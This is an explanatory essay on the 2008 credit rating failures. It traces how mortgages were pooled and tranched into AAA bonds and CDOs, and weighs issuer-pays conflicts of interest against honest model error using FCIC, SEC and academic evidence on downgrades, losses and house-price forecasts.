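# Conflicts of Interest or Honest Model Error: Why Credit Ratings Failed in 2008

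## How mortgages became AAA securities, and two explanations for the ratings that failed

A credit rating is a graded opinion on the risk that a borrower will fail to repay a debt. John Moody published the first ones in 1909, for US railroad bonds, and by 2000 three large agencies remained: Moody's, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Over the next seven years they graded trillions of dollars of securities built from US home loans. Residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS) are claims on the payments from a pool of mortgages. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of them and gave 90% by value its highest grade, AAA. These figures come from *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary paper by the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress created to study the crisis. House prices began to fall in 2006, and by mid-2009 Moody's had downgraded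 about 80% of the AAA RMBS issued in 2006.

One explanation is that the agencies had a conflict of interest. The seller of a security pays the agency that rates it, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. The other explanation is that analysts worked honestly but had weak models of new products. Deven Sharma, then president of S&P, gave the second explanation to Congress in October 2008, testifying that "virtually no one" had anticipated what was happening. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, quote him and treat the choice between the two explanations as a central question about the crisis. The remedy depends on the answer, since changing who pays would do little to fix a bad forecast of house prices. A similar dispute now surrounds AI evaluations, which developers often pay for, host or permit.

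### From a pool of loans to a AAA bond

The process begins with a lender who makes mortgages in order to sell them. Lenders made about $2.5 trillion of home loans in 2006, of which $1.9 trillion went into residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS). Roughly a quarter of the securitized loans were subprime, meaning made to borrowers with weak credit histories, stretched incomes or missing paperwork. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, cites these Moody's figures in its *Proposed Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2008), and adds that demand from securitization encouraged lenders to lower their standards.

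An investment bank, called the underwriter, then arranges for a trust to buy a pool of loans, usually several thousand, with money raised by issuing bonds. Because the trust is a separate legal entity, the lender's creditors cannot claim the loans if the lender goes bankrupt. The bonds are divided into tranches, which are slices with a fixed rank. Borrowers' payments go to the top tranche first, and losses fall on the bottom tranche first. The loss protection beneath a tranche is called its credit enhancement.

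The FCIC staff describe a hypothetical RMBS with 80% of its bonds rated AAA, 15% rated AA or A, 3% rated BBB, and a bottom 2% made up of BB bonds and an unrated "equity" slice. In a $1 billion pool, the first $20 million of losses would wipe out the bottom slice, and every holder above it would still get full principal. The next $30 million would fall on the BBB holders. AAA holders would lose nothing until losses passed $200 million, a fifth of the pool.

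Many of the BBB bonds then went into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by a pool of other debts. An ABS CDO is one backed largely by lower-ranked RMBS tranches. A typical CDO held about 200 securities, which a manager might trade over time, whereas a pool of mortgages stays mostly fixed. In the FCIC staff's example, a CDO made of BBB tranches issues 76% of its own securities at AAA, 14% at A and AA, 6% at BBB and 4% as equity. The lower 24% absorbs losses before the AAA holders do, which looks like more protection than the 20% in the RMBS. The table shows what happens if every underlying mortgage pool suffers the same loss.

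| Loss in every mortgage pool | Loss to RMBS BBB holders | Loss to RMBS AAA holders | Loss to CDO AAA holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| 4% | 67% | 0% | 56% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The CDO's AAA bonds go from untouched to worthless while pool losses rise by less than three percentage points, because the collateral beneath them is itself a thin slice. Now keep the average loss at 4% but spread it unevenly: a fifth of the pools lose 12% and the rest lose 2%. The BBB bonds from the bad pools are worthless, the CDO loses 20% of its collateral, and its AAA holders lose nothing. The AAA grade on the CDO thus depended on a judgement that mortgage pools would not go bad together. (These sums count principal only. Real deals also had excess spread, the surplus of borrowers' interest over what the trust owed, which could cover some losses first.)

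Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate the principle with two $1 bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. An issuer pools them and sells a senior and a junior claim of $1 each. If defaults are independent, the senior claim fails only when both bonds default, which happens 1% of the time, and the junior claim fails 19% of the time. If the issuer then pools that junior claim with an identical one from another pair of bonds and tranches again, the new senior claim fails 3.6% of the time, less often than the original bonds. If defaults were perfectly correlated, the first senior claim would fail 10% of the time, as often as a single bond. Coval, Jurek and Stafford also find that errors too small to change the rating of an underlying bond can greatly change the rating of a security built through several rounds of pooling and tranching.

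CDOs became some of the largest buyers of subprime RMBS. In the CDOs that Fitch rated, the average share of subprime RMBS in the collateral rose from 43.3% in 2003 to 71.3% in 2006, according to the SEC. Some CDOs held no bonds and instead sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a named bond fails, so their underwriters no longer had to wait to accumulate real RMBS. Pension funds, insurers, banks, mutual funds and foreign institutions bought the securities at the end of the chain. Late in the boom, though, the firms that arranged CDOs increasingly kept the senior tranches, other CDOs bought the middle ones, and hedge funds took the equity, according to the FCIC's final report. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008) counted seven informational frictions along the subprime chain. The rating agencies were supposed to relieve the one that mattered most to distant buyers, who could not inspect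 the loans themselves.

### What a rating states, and how a deal obtained one

A AAA rating is an estimate of credit risk, which the agencies measured in different ways. S&P and Fitch rated a bond by its probability of default. Moody's rated it by expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the average share of the investment that holders lose in a default. If two bonds each have a 2% chance of default, but holders would lose 10% of their investment on one and 90% on the other, the expected losses are 0.2% and 1.8%. Investors and regulators mostly treated the agencies' scales as equivalent despite this difference.

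The standards were strict. Moody's benchmark for AAA was an expected loss below 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond. The limit for Baa1, two steps above the lowest investment grade, Baa3, was $6,050. Fitch's historical tables put the ten-year default probability of a AAA corporate bond at 0.19%. Moody's compared each tranche with a fixed number before grading it, so its ratings can be measured against an absolute standard, even though the agencies stress that ratings only rank bonds by their long-run prospects. Under that interpretation, many AAA bonds could fail in a terrible year without changing the ranking.

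For an RMBS, a Moody's analyst used the features of the loans to estimate the pool's average loss and the uncertainty around it, calculated how much of that loss would reach each tranche, and compared the result with the benchmarks. For a CDO, the analyst used the existing ratings of the bonds in the pool to estimate their default and recovery rates, then added an assumption about how much defaults would coincide. Any mistake in the RMBS ratings therefore passed into the CDO rating. In both cases a committee set the published rating, which could differ from the modelled one.

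Griffin and Tang describe how underwriters dealt with the agencies over this calculation. The underwriter sent an outline of the CDO to a business manager at the agency, who passed it to an analytical manager. If the agency took the job, the two sides might debate the assumptions, often before the pool was complete, when the analyst had only its projected contents to work from. An underwriter who disliked the outcome could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. Offering documents commonly made particular grades a condition of the sale. For example, a CDO called Independence III could not issue its top notes without AAA ratings from both S&P and Moody's.

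CDO structurers also had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. Open methods let outsiders check an agency's work, but they also let an underwriter try many designs and submit the one that just passes. This search will tend to find designs on which the model is too lenient, so even an honest agency will overrate the deals it receives more than it would a random sample.

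### Who paid, and why buyers relied on the grade

Until the 1970s, investors paid the rating agencies by subscribing to their research. The industry then moved to issuer-pays, in which the seller of a security chooses and pays the agency. Coval and colleagues report that in 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured finance, the business of pooling and tranching debts, and 32% from its traditional work on corporate bonds. An agency could also lose this business quickly. Between 2003 and 2004, Moody's share of new CDO ratings fell from over 90% to between 60% and 70%, then recovered by late 2005.

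The usual defence of the issuer-pays model is that agencies must protect their reputations, because an agency whose ratings are worthless has nothing to sell. Regulation weakened that discipline by creating demand for ratings regardless of their accuracy. US bank regulators began using ratings in 1931, and later rules relied on them to limit what money market funds and pension funds could hold and to set how much capital banks must keep. In 1975 the SEC, fearing that brokers' demand for high ratings would encourage inflated ones, decided to recognize only the ratings of approved agencies. Investors had few ways to check ratings themselves. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, acknowledged that they generally could not get data on individual loans. The agencies also had strong defences in court, because judges had accepted that ratings were opinions.

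None of this proves that fees changed any rating. An agency paid by investors could also have clients who want high ratings, and an agency with a strong incentive to inflate ratings may still choose not to.

### The two explanations and the ground between them

The conflict-of-interest explanation is that the agencies inflated ratings because issuers paid them. A rating is inflated if it is better than the rater's own standard and the information available at the time would justify. The other explanation is honest model error, a mistake that the rater would have made with the same data and analysts even if it had no commercial stake in the result.

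Griffin and Tang ask whether agencies "knowingly" inflated their ratings or truthfully gave their best assessment. The counterfactual of what a rater with no stake would have said also covers an analyst who drifts towards the convenient assumption without noticing. That analyst hasn't lied, but the stake has still changed the grade. Both causes can also affect the same bond. Suppose the right grade was BBB, a rater with no stake would have said A, and the agency published AAA. Honest error then accounts for the step from BBB to A, and the conflict of interest accounts for the step from A to AAA.

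Three other mechanisms fit neither description neatly.

Ratings shopping, in which an issuer seeks several opinions and pays for the most favourable, can inflate ratings even when no agency is biased. Suppose three agencies estimate how much of a pool deserves AAA, with independent, bell-shaped errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of four percentage points. The highest estimate will on average be about 3.4 points too high, and an issuer who needs only one rating will buy that one. Shopping has less effect when a deal needs two AAA ratings. The second-highest estimate then sets the size of the AAA tranche, and with three agencies that is the middle one, which on average is right. Most RMBS had more than one rating, so simple shopping explains less about their ratings than is often assumed.

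Motivated model choice occurs when a rating agency selects, keeps or delays a model because of its commercial effect. Analysts may then apply the model faithfully, and every published rating may match its output. The conflict of interest affects the earlier choice of model, which the files for individual deals may not record.

An agency may neglect to improve its models because data and modellers cost money and greater accuracy brings in no extra revenue. Nobody there specifically wants lenient ratings, and the agency would be just as slow to adopt a better model that happened to favour issuers. By the definitions above, this is honest model error, because the agency is trying to save money and has no stake in the result. It becomes a conflict of interest if the agency holds back because it expects the better model to lose it deals.

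The timing of Moody's mortgage models shows how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. In 2003, Moody's introduced a model that ran each loan through 1,250 economic scenarios, but only for prime and near-prime pools. It phased in the subprime version in late 2006, when the housing downturn was well under way. Deliberate delay could have caused that gap, but so could a wish to save money or the ordinary difficulty of modeling loans with a short history.

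### Five tests

Internal documents have not settled which explanation is right. When the SEC released its *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008), Lori Richards, who directed the office responsible, said in the announcement that the staff had found shortcomings in the ratings processes of every firm they examined. But according to Griffin and Tang, the evidence of misconduct found in more than two million emails consisted mainly of a few embarrassing messages. Choosing between the explanations therefore depends largely on patterns across many ratings, and five kinds of pattern can help.

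The direction of the rating errors does not by itself show whether fees or honest mistakes caused them. Honest, independent mistakes should make some ratings too high and others too low, while mistakes driven by fees should tend to make them too high. But honest mistakes can also share a cause. Moody's gave AAA to 42,625 RMBS tranches between 2000 and 2007, and one mistaken view of national house prices would push nearly all of those ratings the same way, so they amount to far fewer than 42,625 separate pieces of evidence. Issuers who chose the agency offering the most favourable rating would also push published ratings upwards, even if no agency was biased.

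A rating committee may depart from its agency's model for a good reason, such as a flaw in the legal documents that the model omits. Honest adjustments should go in both directions, follow from identifiable features of the deal and improve the forecast. Adjustments made to please issuers should mostly raise the grade and predict worse performance. A researcher who lacks some of the committee's information can mistake sound judgement for favouritism. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and assume that a rating was free of favouritism because it matched the model. A match clears the analyst who applied the model, but managers may have chosen that model to please issuers, and an underwriter with the software can design a deal that needs no adjustment.

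If conflicts of interest inflated ratings, issuers who brought an agency more business should have received better grades than other issuers with identical pools, whereas under honest error the grades should have been the same. Identical pools are hard to find, however. Large clients might also have earned easier terms on merit, since Moody's lowered its loss estimates for lenders it considered good and raised them for those it considered poor, or their staff might have been better at searching the rating software for favorable results. Finding no difference between clients wouldn't rule out a conflict either, because an agency might have relaxed its standards for everyone to protect its market share.

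Honest error is a more plausible explanation if people who had the same data but no fee at stake made the same mistake, and a less plausible one if they saw the danger. In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, a sister company of the rating business, forecast that national house prices would probably fall in 2007 and that nearly 20 metropolitan areas would see a crash. This counts against the claim that the fall was unforeseeable, but an analyst who accepted the forecast would still have had to work out what it meant for a bond with thick protection beneath it. Market prices also gave an early warning. By 27 February 2007 an index tied to BBB subprime bonds from late 2006 had dropped from 100 to 67.13, about eight months before Moody's downgraded such bonds on a large scale. However, prices move with investors' appetite for risk as well as with expected defaults. Outsiders may also have biases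 of their own, and hindsight makes it easy to pick out the forecasters who were right.

**Response to bad news.** An honest rater should revise old grades and tighten new ones as evidence arrives, while a rater protecting its fees has reason to wait until the deals stop. According to FCIC staff, Moody's reported a sharp rise in early foreclosures in January 2007. In March it wrote that it was generally too soon to tell whether losses would materially exceed its original expectations, and two weeks later it published stress scenarios in which some CDO bonds fell by ten or more notches. In April it projected losses of 6% to 8% on 2006 subprime pools but still did not expect a material number of downgrades among bonds rated A or higher. Its first mass downgrade, of 399 subprime tranches, came on 10 July, and it kept rating large volumes of new securities until that summer. The continued rating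 of new securities is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than the slow downgrades of old bonds, because fees came from new deals. Slow downgrades are weaker evidence because agencies aim for ratings that stay stable through the business cycle, actual losses trail missed payments by months, and honest forecasters are also reluctant to abandon a view they have published.

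## How wrong the ratings were

How wrong the ratings appear depends on the measure. Some writers count later downgrades, some count falls in market price, and others count the principal that holders never got back. A bond can do badly on one measure and well on another. An agency may cut a bond to junk (below investment grade) because it expects losses that then turn out to be small. A price may halve because frightened holders all want to sell at once. Unpaid principal is closest to what agencies forecast when they rate a bond, but it takes years to accumulate.

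### Downgrades

Moody's downgraded structured finance securities 986 times in 2006, 8,109 times in 2007 and 36,880 times in the first nine months of 2008. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) takes these counts from Moody's records and breaks them down by type of security. Moody's classified bonds backed by home equity loans, a market label that covered most subprime deals, as asset-backed securities rather than RMBS.

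| Type of security | Downgrades in 2007 | Downgrades in January to September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed securities | 5,246 | 12,522 |
| RMBS | 1,388 | 13,492 |
| CDOs | 1,057 | 8,086 |
| Commercial mortgage securities | 85 | 257 |

Securities backed by home equity loans or first mortgages accounted for 64% of the downgrades over the two years. Commercial mortgage securities accounted for about 1%, although their issuers paid for ratings in the same way. The fee arrangement alone therefore cannot explain which ratings collapsed, though the data end early in the commercial property downturn.

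The downgrades were also unusually deep, averaging 5.6 notches in 2008 (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A2 to A3). In 2002, a bad year for companies, Moody's downgraded about 30% of its corporate bonds, but by only 1.8 notches on average. AAA securities received 31% of the 2008 downgrades. Benmelech and Dlugosz infer from the size of the cuts that the original ratings were inflated, but an honest rater that had used a bad model would have had to make equally large cuts.

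*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cited analysts' often-quoted finding that the agencies had cut more than 90% of the AAA subprime RMBS issued in 2006 and 2007 to junk. But the downgrades were still only opinions, from the same firms whose first opinions had failed, and by then those firms had reason to err towards harshness.

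### Principal lost on mortgage bonds

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, measured the actual payments and losses on non-agency RMBS, which carry no guarantee from a government-backed body such as Fannie Mae. They started with a trade publication's list of 2,824 deals, found about 96% of them by value in Bloomberg's database, and then searched for related deals back to 1987. The resulting dataset has monthly payment and loss records for 143,232 securities with an original principal of $5.8 trillion. For the securities issued up to 2008, they added up the losses to December 2013.

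AAA securities had lost 2.3% of their principal on average (2.2% in the detailed results). AAA subprime securities had lost only 0.42%, and even those issued between 2006 and 2008 had lost less than 0.7%. These are largely the bonds the agencies had cut to junk.

The worst AAA losses, 6.5%, were on Alt-A bonds, whose borrowers had better credit than subprime borrowers but often lacked full paperwork. Across all grades, Alt-A and subprime bonds lost similar amounts, 10.9% and 10.0%, so the difference among AAA bonds came mainly from credit enhancement, the protection beneath them. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, put that protection at an average of 23% in subprime deals and only 6% in prime and Alt-A deals. The agencies trusted Alt-A borrowers more and required too little protection against losses on their loans. An honest misjudgement of borrowers explains that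 pattern at least as easily as a favour to issuers does, since the issuers of subprime deals paid fees too.

Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the misrating of AAA securities was modest. In one of their two supporting tests, they re-rated each security based on its actual loss, using Moody's table of expected losses. About 75% of AAA securities lost little or nothing and so kept their rating, while a large share of those rated A or below did not. This test is lenient because any bond that lost nothing gets a AAA rating, even a risky one that was lucky.

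In the other test, the researchers compared AAA securities with the average AA security, using information available at issue, such as borrowers' credit scores. 40% of AAA securities looked riskier than the average AA one when any loss counted as a failure, but 3% did when only losses above 10% of principal counted. The agencies had therefore ranked the bonds fairly well by their risk of large losses, though every grade could still have been too high.

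Whether the losses were "modest" also depends on the comparison. Ospina and Uhlig are responding to the popular belief that AAA holders suffered huge losses, but they accept that one might expect a 2.2% loss over six years from BBB bonds, not AAA ones. Moody's limit on expected loss for AAA bonds was 0.0055% over ten years. The average AAA loss was 400 times that limit, and the loss on AAA subprime bonds was about 76 times. Ospina and Uhlig also find signs that the agencies lowered their standards in the years before the crisis, even after allowing for house prices.

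### Why CDOs did so much worse

Ospina and Uhlig left out CDOs, where the losses were far larger. Cordell and colleagues identified 727 ABS CDOs issued between 1999 and 2007, totaling $641 billion, and estimated that holders would lose $420 billion, or 65%. Many of these deals had two layers of AAA bonds. The senior AAA tranches lost 55% on average and the junior AAA tranches 80%. Bonds rated below AAA lost more than 90%.

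Market prices affect these estimates more than they affect the RMBS figures. By March 2011, 71% of the losses had already happened, some in deals that had sold their collateral for whatever the market would pay. Cordell and colleagues estimated the other 29% by valuing the remaining collateral, partly from market prices, as if the CDOs had sold it immediately. The comparison with RMBS is therefore inexact, but no plausible correction would close the gap between 2% and 55%.

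AAA ratings were further off for CDOs than for subprime bonds mainly because the CDOs held thin BBB slices of subprime deals. On average, the BBB bonds in a subprime deal were worthless once the pool had lost 8%. In early 2007, forecasters expected subprime pools to lose between 3% and 5%. Losses had to reach five to eight times the forecast to touch a AAA subprime bond, but only 1.5 to 2.5 times the forecast to wipe out a CDO made of BBB bonds, if those bonds failed together. Yet the junior AAA tranches of such CDOs had average protection of 25%, about the same as the 23% beneath AAA subprime bonds.

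Ospina and Uhlig's results allow a rough check on this explanation. BBB-rated RMBS issued between 2006 and 2008 lost about 71% of their principal. If a CDO held only such bonds and had 25% protection beneath its AAA tranches, the first 25 points of loss would use up that protection. The other 46 would fall on the AAA holders, who own 75% of the deal, so they would lose about 61% of their principal. This is between the two AAA averages that Cordell and colleagues found.

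Pooling RMBS into CDOs did little to spread the risk, because each RMBS already mixed loans from many parts of the country. In a sample of 534 ABS CDOs, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that about three quarters of the collateral dated from 2005 and 2006, close to the peak in house prices. The CDOs also shared many of the same bonds. Cordell and colleagues traced 5,496 BBB subprime bonds that appeared 36,901 times in CDO collateral, either directly or through credit default swaps. In this way $64 billion of BBB bonds became $140 billion of collateral, and an investor who bought several CDOs could be exposed to the same bond through each of them.

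The agencies had some warning that these structures were fragile. CDOs issued from 1999 to 2003 lost between 20% and 29%, and Cordell and colleagues attribute much of this to the recession at the start of the decade. Many early deals held a mixture of assets that did badly in that recession, including aircraft leases and loans on manufactured housing. CDO managers responded by moving into mortgage bonds, which had performed well until then.

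### Prices, missed returns and government support

Griffin (2020), in *Ten Years of Evidence*, gives a much harsher account of AAA mortgage bonds, based on their prices. (He discloses that he worked as an expert for the US Department of Justice in its cases against S&P and Moody's.) An index of AAA subprime bonds from 2007 fell 75% and had recovered to only half its original value by the end of 2013. Anyone who had to sell during those years took a loss, even if the bond later repaid in full.

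But Stanton and Wallace (2011), whom Ospina and Uhlig cite, found that no reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults could explain how low the AAA index fell.

Griffin also objects that investors who eventually recover most of their principal have still missed returns they could have earned elsewhere. By December 2019, prices of non-agency RMBS had recovered to 90% of their original value. Over the same period, he puts the total return on an index of government-backed mortgage bonds at 166.4%, helped by falling interest rates. He appears to compare a price with a return that includes interest, which would exaggerate the gap. Ospina and Uhlig find a smaller shortfall. They calculate that investors who bought AAA securities at issue earned 2.4% to 3.3% a year, depending on the value of the principal still outstanding in 2013, while ten-year Treasury bonds yielded 3% to 4% in 2008.

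Falling interest rates probably reduced both the returns and the losses. Almost 90% of subprime bonds paid floating interest, so their holders' income fell with short-term rates. Lower rates also made payments easier for borrowers with adjustable mortgages. When borrowers still paid fixed rates, the trust collected the same interest but owed bondholders less, which left a larger surplus to absorb losses. Government support for banks and the mortgage market may have prevented further losses of principal by holding up house prices.

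Neither Griffin nor Ospina and Uhlig measure how much principal these policies saved. In one of Ospina and Uhlig's regressions, an extra 1% fall in house prices between 2006 and 2009 went with an extra loss of about 0.5% of principal. At that rate, if government support prevented a further 10% fall, it would have saved roughly 5% of principal across bonds of all grades, compared with the 6.3% that holders actually lost. This estimate is rough because the regression compares states that were all under the same national policies. The effect on AAA bonds would also have depended on how much protection they had left.

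### What a bad outcome can prove

Even a perfect rater would sometimes give AAA to a bond that later failed, and a single crash can make many such bonds fail at once. Ospina and Uhlig point out that they could observe only one history, the one in which the crisis happened.

One way around this is to ask how unlikely a crash must have been for the ratings to be right. Suppose AAA bonds would lose nothing without a crash, and would lose as much in a crash as they actually did. Their expected loss is then the probability of a crash multiplied by that loss. The table shows the highest probability that would keep the expected loss within Moody's ten-year limit of 0.0055%.

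| AAA securities | Average principal lost | Highest ten-year chance of a crash consistent with AAA |
|---|---|---|
| Subprime RMBS | 0.42% | 1 in 76 |
| All non-agency RMBS | 2.2% | 1 in 400 |
| Alt-A RMBS | 6.5% | 1 in 1,200 |
| ABS CDOs, senior AAA | 55% | 1 in 10,000 |
| ABS CDOs, junior AAA | 80% | 1 in 14,500 |

A careful rater in 2006 might have defended odds of 1 in 76 over a decade. Odds of 1 in 10,000 imply one such crash every 100,000 years, and nobody had the evidence to support that. The CDO ratings were therefore wrong by Moody's own standard, even allowing for bad luck, while the case against AAA subprime RMBS is much less clear. If government support reduced the losses, the true odds would have to be longer still. But a wrong rating is not necessarily inflated, because a rater with no commercial stake could have been just as overconfident.

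False information about the loans could also have made an honest rating wrong. Griffin reports an estimate that 48.8% of the loans in non-agency RMBS had an inflated appraisal, an undisclosed second mortgage, or a false claim that the owner would live in the house. An agency that relied on the reported data would have underestimated the risk even with a sound model, although it might still deserve blame for failing to check them.

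Griffin reports that Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund (2017) compared different kinds of securities over a longer period and found that ratings were considerably less accurate for more complex types, both before and during the crisis. Bad luck is a weaker excuse given this finding, since the crash cannot explain errors that came before it. Griffin's explanation is that complexity leaves more room for subjective assumptions, and so for inflated ratings. However, complex securities are also harder for an honest rater to model.

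## The mortgage loss forecast and its history of rising house prices

Every RMBS rating depended on a forecast of how much the pool of mortgages would lose. If the forecast was too low, every tranche had too little protection beneath it. The FCIC staff used Moody's publications to work out how the agency made this forecast for subprime pools from about 1996 to the end of 2006.

### From loan data to credit enhancement

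The model used roughly twenty facts about the loans, including the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the house), and whether the borrower had documented their income. It estimated how many borrowers would default and what share of the loan the lender would lose in each default, called the severity. The loan-to-value ratio had a large effect. In one of Moody's hypothetical pools, raising the average ratio by ten percentage points raised the expected loss from 2.96% to 4.76%.

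Moody's then allowed for uncertainty by assuming that pool losses followed a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of bad outcomes. To rate a tranche, the analyst took every pool loss larger than the tranche's credit enhancement, multiplied the excess by its probability, and added up the results to get the tranche's expected loss.

Suppose a pool has an expected loss of 4% and a standard deviation of 2%. A AAA tranche then needs about 14% protection to stay within Moody's ten-year expected-loss limit of 0.0055%. If the expected loss rises to 8% and the standard deviation to 4%, the tranche needs about 32%. The average AAA subprime tranche had 23%, which could be more than enough or far too little if the forecast was off by a few points.

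This version of the model did not simulate house prices. Moody's raised or lowered a loan's estimated losses based on its view of the local housing market, and it reduced the standard deviation for pools spread across many areas. Spreading loans around the country protects bondholders if prices crash in one city but does little if prices fall everywhere.

Moody's newer model for prime and near-prime pools did include house prices. Each of its 1,250 scenarios had its own path for interest rates and for each state's unemployment and house prices. Across the scenarios, house prices rose by an average of about 4% a year. If every scenario counted equally, one scenario in which AAA holders lost more than 7% of their principal would have broken the ten-year limit. The AAA grade therefore depended on how bad the worst few price paths were, and Moody's had to choose those paths with very little relevant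 history.

### How rising prices hide defaults

Suppose a family buys a $200,000 house with a $190,000 loan. Two years later the main earner loses their job, and the family can no longer pay. They still owe about $190,000, and selling the house costs 6% of its price.

| House prices over the two years | Sale price | Left after selling costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% a year | $242,000 | $227,480 | The family repays the loan and keeps about $37,000 |
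| No change | $200,000 | $188,000 | The family is $2,000 short |
| Down 10% a year | $162,000 | $152,280 | The family is nearly $38,000 short and probably defaults |

When house prices are rising, a family that can no longer afford its mortgage can often sell the house or refinance. The lender's records then show a loan repaid early, which looks like a success, even though the same family might have defaulted if prices were falling. A model fitted to those records will treat such borrowers as safe. It will also underestimate severity, the share of a loan lost after a default, because lenders recover most of their money on the few houses they repossess while prices are rising.

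Refinancing hides trouble in a similar way. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, point out that a struggling borrower might refinance several times before defaulting. After two refinancings, data that track individual loans would show two loans repaid and one default, although the owner lost the house.

Nearly all the good data on subprime loans came from years when national house prices were rising. The industry's main loan database had little data on loans made before 1999, and there were hardly any subprime loans before 1998. Some analysts also doubted that loans made before 2001 were comparable with later ones. In June 2005, analysts at one investment bank told clients that they would not project losses for price falls steeper than 2.5%, because their data contained no meaningful declines.

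The agencies had an excellent record over the same period. Of the 6,137 mortgage securities that S&P rated AAA between 1978 and 2004, it had downgraded 0.5%, and 0.07% had defaulted.

More borrowers also had little equity or incomplete paperwork, and second mortgages made some of the extra leverage hard for investors to see. But Gerardi and colleagues find that the mix of loans changed too little to explain the rise in defaults. Loans made in 2006 defaulted more often on average than the riskiest category of loans made in 2004.

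### What analysts expected if prices fell

A forecaster could have underestimated foreclosures by misjudging how borrowers respond when prices fall, or by misjudging how far prices would fall. Gerardi and colleagues separate these errors with a simple identity:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Here f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The term df/dp measures how sensitive foreclosures are to prices, and dp/dt measures how prices change over time.

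To test whether anyone could have estimated in time how sensitive defaults were to house prices, researchers fitted models to data up to 2004 and then supplied the house prices that actually followed. The model fitted to the industry's loan data predicted that 9.3% of subprime loans made in 2005 would default within three years, compared with 7.9% of those made in 2004. The actual increase was much larger.

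Property records from Massachusetts follow each owner from purchase to sale or foreclosure and cover the state's housing bust of the early 1990s. A model fitted to the records from 2000 to 2004 accounted for 63% of the later foreclosures among people who bought with subprime loans in 2005. Adding the data from the 1990s, including the bust, cut that share to about a third. Few borrowers in the earlier bust had subprime loans, so the longer history made subprime borrowers look safer than they were. The lack of price falls in the data therefore only partly excuses the bad forecasts, because a model could learn much of how foreclosures respond to prices from differences between owners in a rising market.

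Analysts at the time did much the same by comparing cities. In April 2006 one bank noted that 20% of borrowers were behind on their payments in Greeley, Colorado, where house prices had risen 6% since the loans began, compared with 2% in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88%. If the bank had extended its estimated curve relating late payments to price changes to a 20% price fall, it would have predicted that 35% of borrowers would fall behind. The actual figure for a comparable set of deals in 2008 was 39%.

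The best evidence on the probability of a crash comes from an August 2005 report in which an investment bank set out five scenarios for house prices. Gerardi and colleagues call the bank Bank B. They studied J.P. Morgan, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Lehman Brothers, but do not reveal which is which.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | 15% |
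| Modestly aggressive | Up 8% a year | 15% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% |

In its meltdown scenario, Bank B expected subprime deals to lose 17.1% of their principal. House prices over the next three years fell slightly faster than the scenario assumed, and by 2008 market prices implied losses of 17% to 22% on similar deals. Bank B was about right on how sensitive losses were to house prices, but it gave only a 5% chance to a fall like the one that happened.

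Someone who accepted Bank B's forecast could have defended the AAA ratings on a subprime deal, but not those on CDOs built from its BBB tranches. By the averages in Cordell and colleagues' data, a pool loss of 17.1% would have spared the deal's AAA tranches but wiped out its BBB tranches, and with them any CDO made of such bonds. A 5% chance of total loss is about 900 times Moody's ten-year limit for AAA.

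S&P made a different error. In September 2005 it tested a scenario in which house prices fell 30% over two years for half of the pool and 10% for the other half. It predicted losses of only 5.8% and no downgrades of investment-grade bonds. Analysts at another bank, Bank A, ran the same scenario and publicly objected that S&P's figure was less than half of theirs. In May 2006 S&P published a harsher version that included a mild recession, and still expected no downgrades of A-rated bonds and few of BBB-rated ones.

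Gerardi and colleagues conclude that S&P greatly underestimated how sensitive foreclosures were to house prices. In a comment published with their paper, the economist Deborah Lucas thinks it more likely that S&P understood this sensitivity but mishandled the correlation between mortgages. However, the 5.8% was S&P's estimate of the average loss on the pool after prices had fallen. Correlation affects how widely losses vary around an average, so it cannot explain why the average was so low.

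This counts against the claim that S&P made a mistake anyone would have made, since a bank with its own reasons for optimism predicted a much larger loss in the same scenario. It does not prove that fees caused the error. S&P's forecast for the first three years was close to what happened, and it went wrong mainly on later losses, for which its short history had the least data. But Gerardi and colleagues also note that forecasts from these models varied widely depending on how the modeller specified them. Anyone who wanted an optimistic forecast could have chosen the specification that predicted the fewest defaults.

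Lucas also doubts that the banks' reports reflect what their analysts believed. A bank that published a high probability of a housing crash would in effect have been telling clients to sell mortgage bonds, so its analysts had a reason to call a crash unlikely. How bankers used their own money is a better guide to their beliefs. If the analysts privately thought a crash was more likely than the published 5%, the AAA ratings on CDOs are even harder to defend.

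### When lenders stopped looking beyond the score

A model can also fail because the people it describes change their behaviour. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) apply it to mortgages in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*.

A lender who keeps a loan has good reason to learn what a credit score misses, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. A lender who plans to sell the loan has less reason, because investors pay according to the score and other recorded facts. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score, but eighty have a 5% chance of default and twenty have a 40% chance. A careful lender interviews them all, turns away the risky twenty, and sees 5% of its loans default. A lender who skips the interviews lends to everyone, and 12% default. A model fitted to the careful lender's records will still predict 5% for the second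 lender's loans, because the scores are the same.

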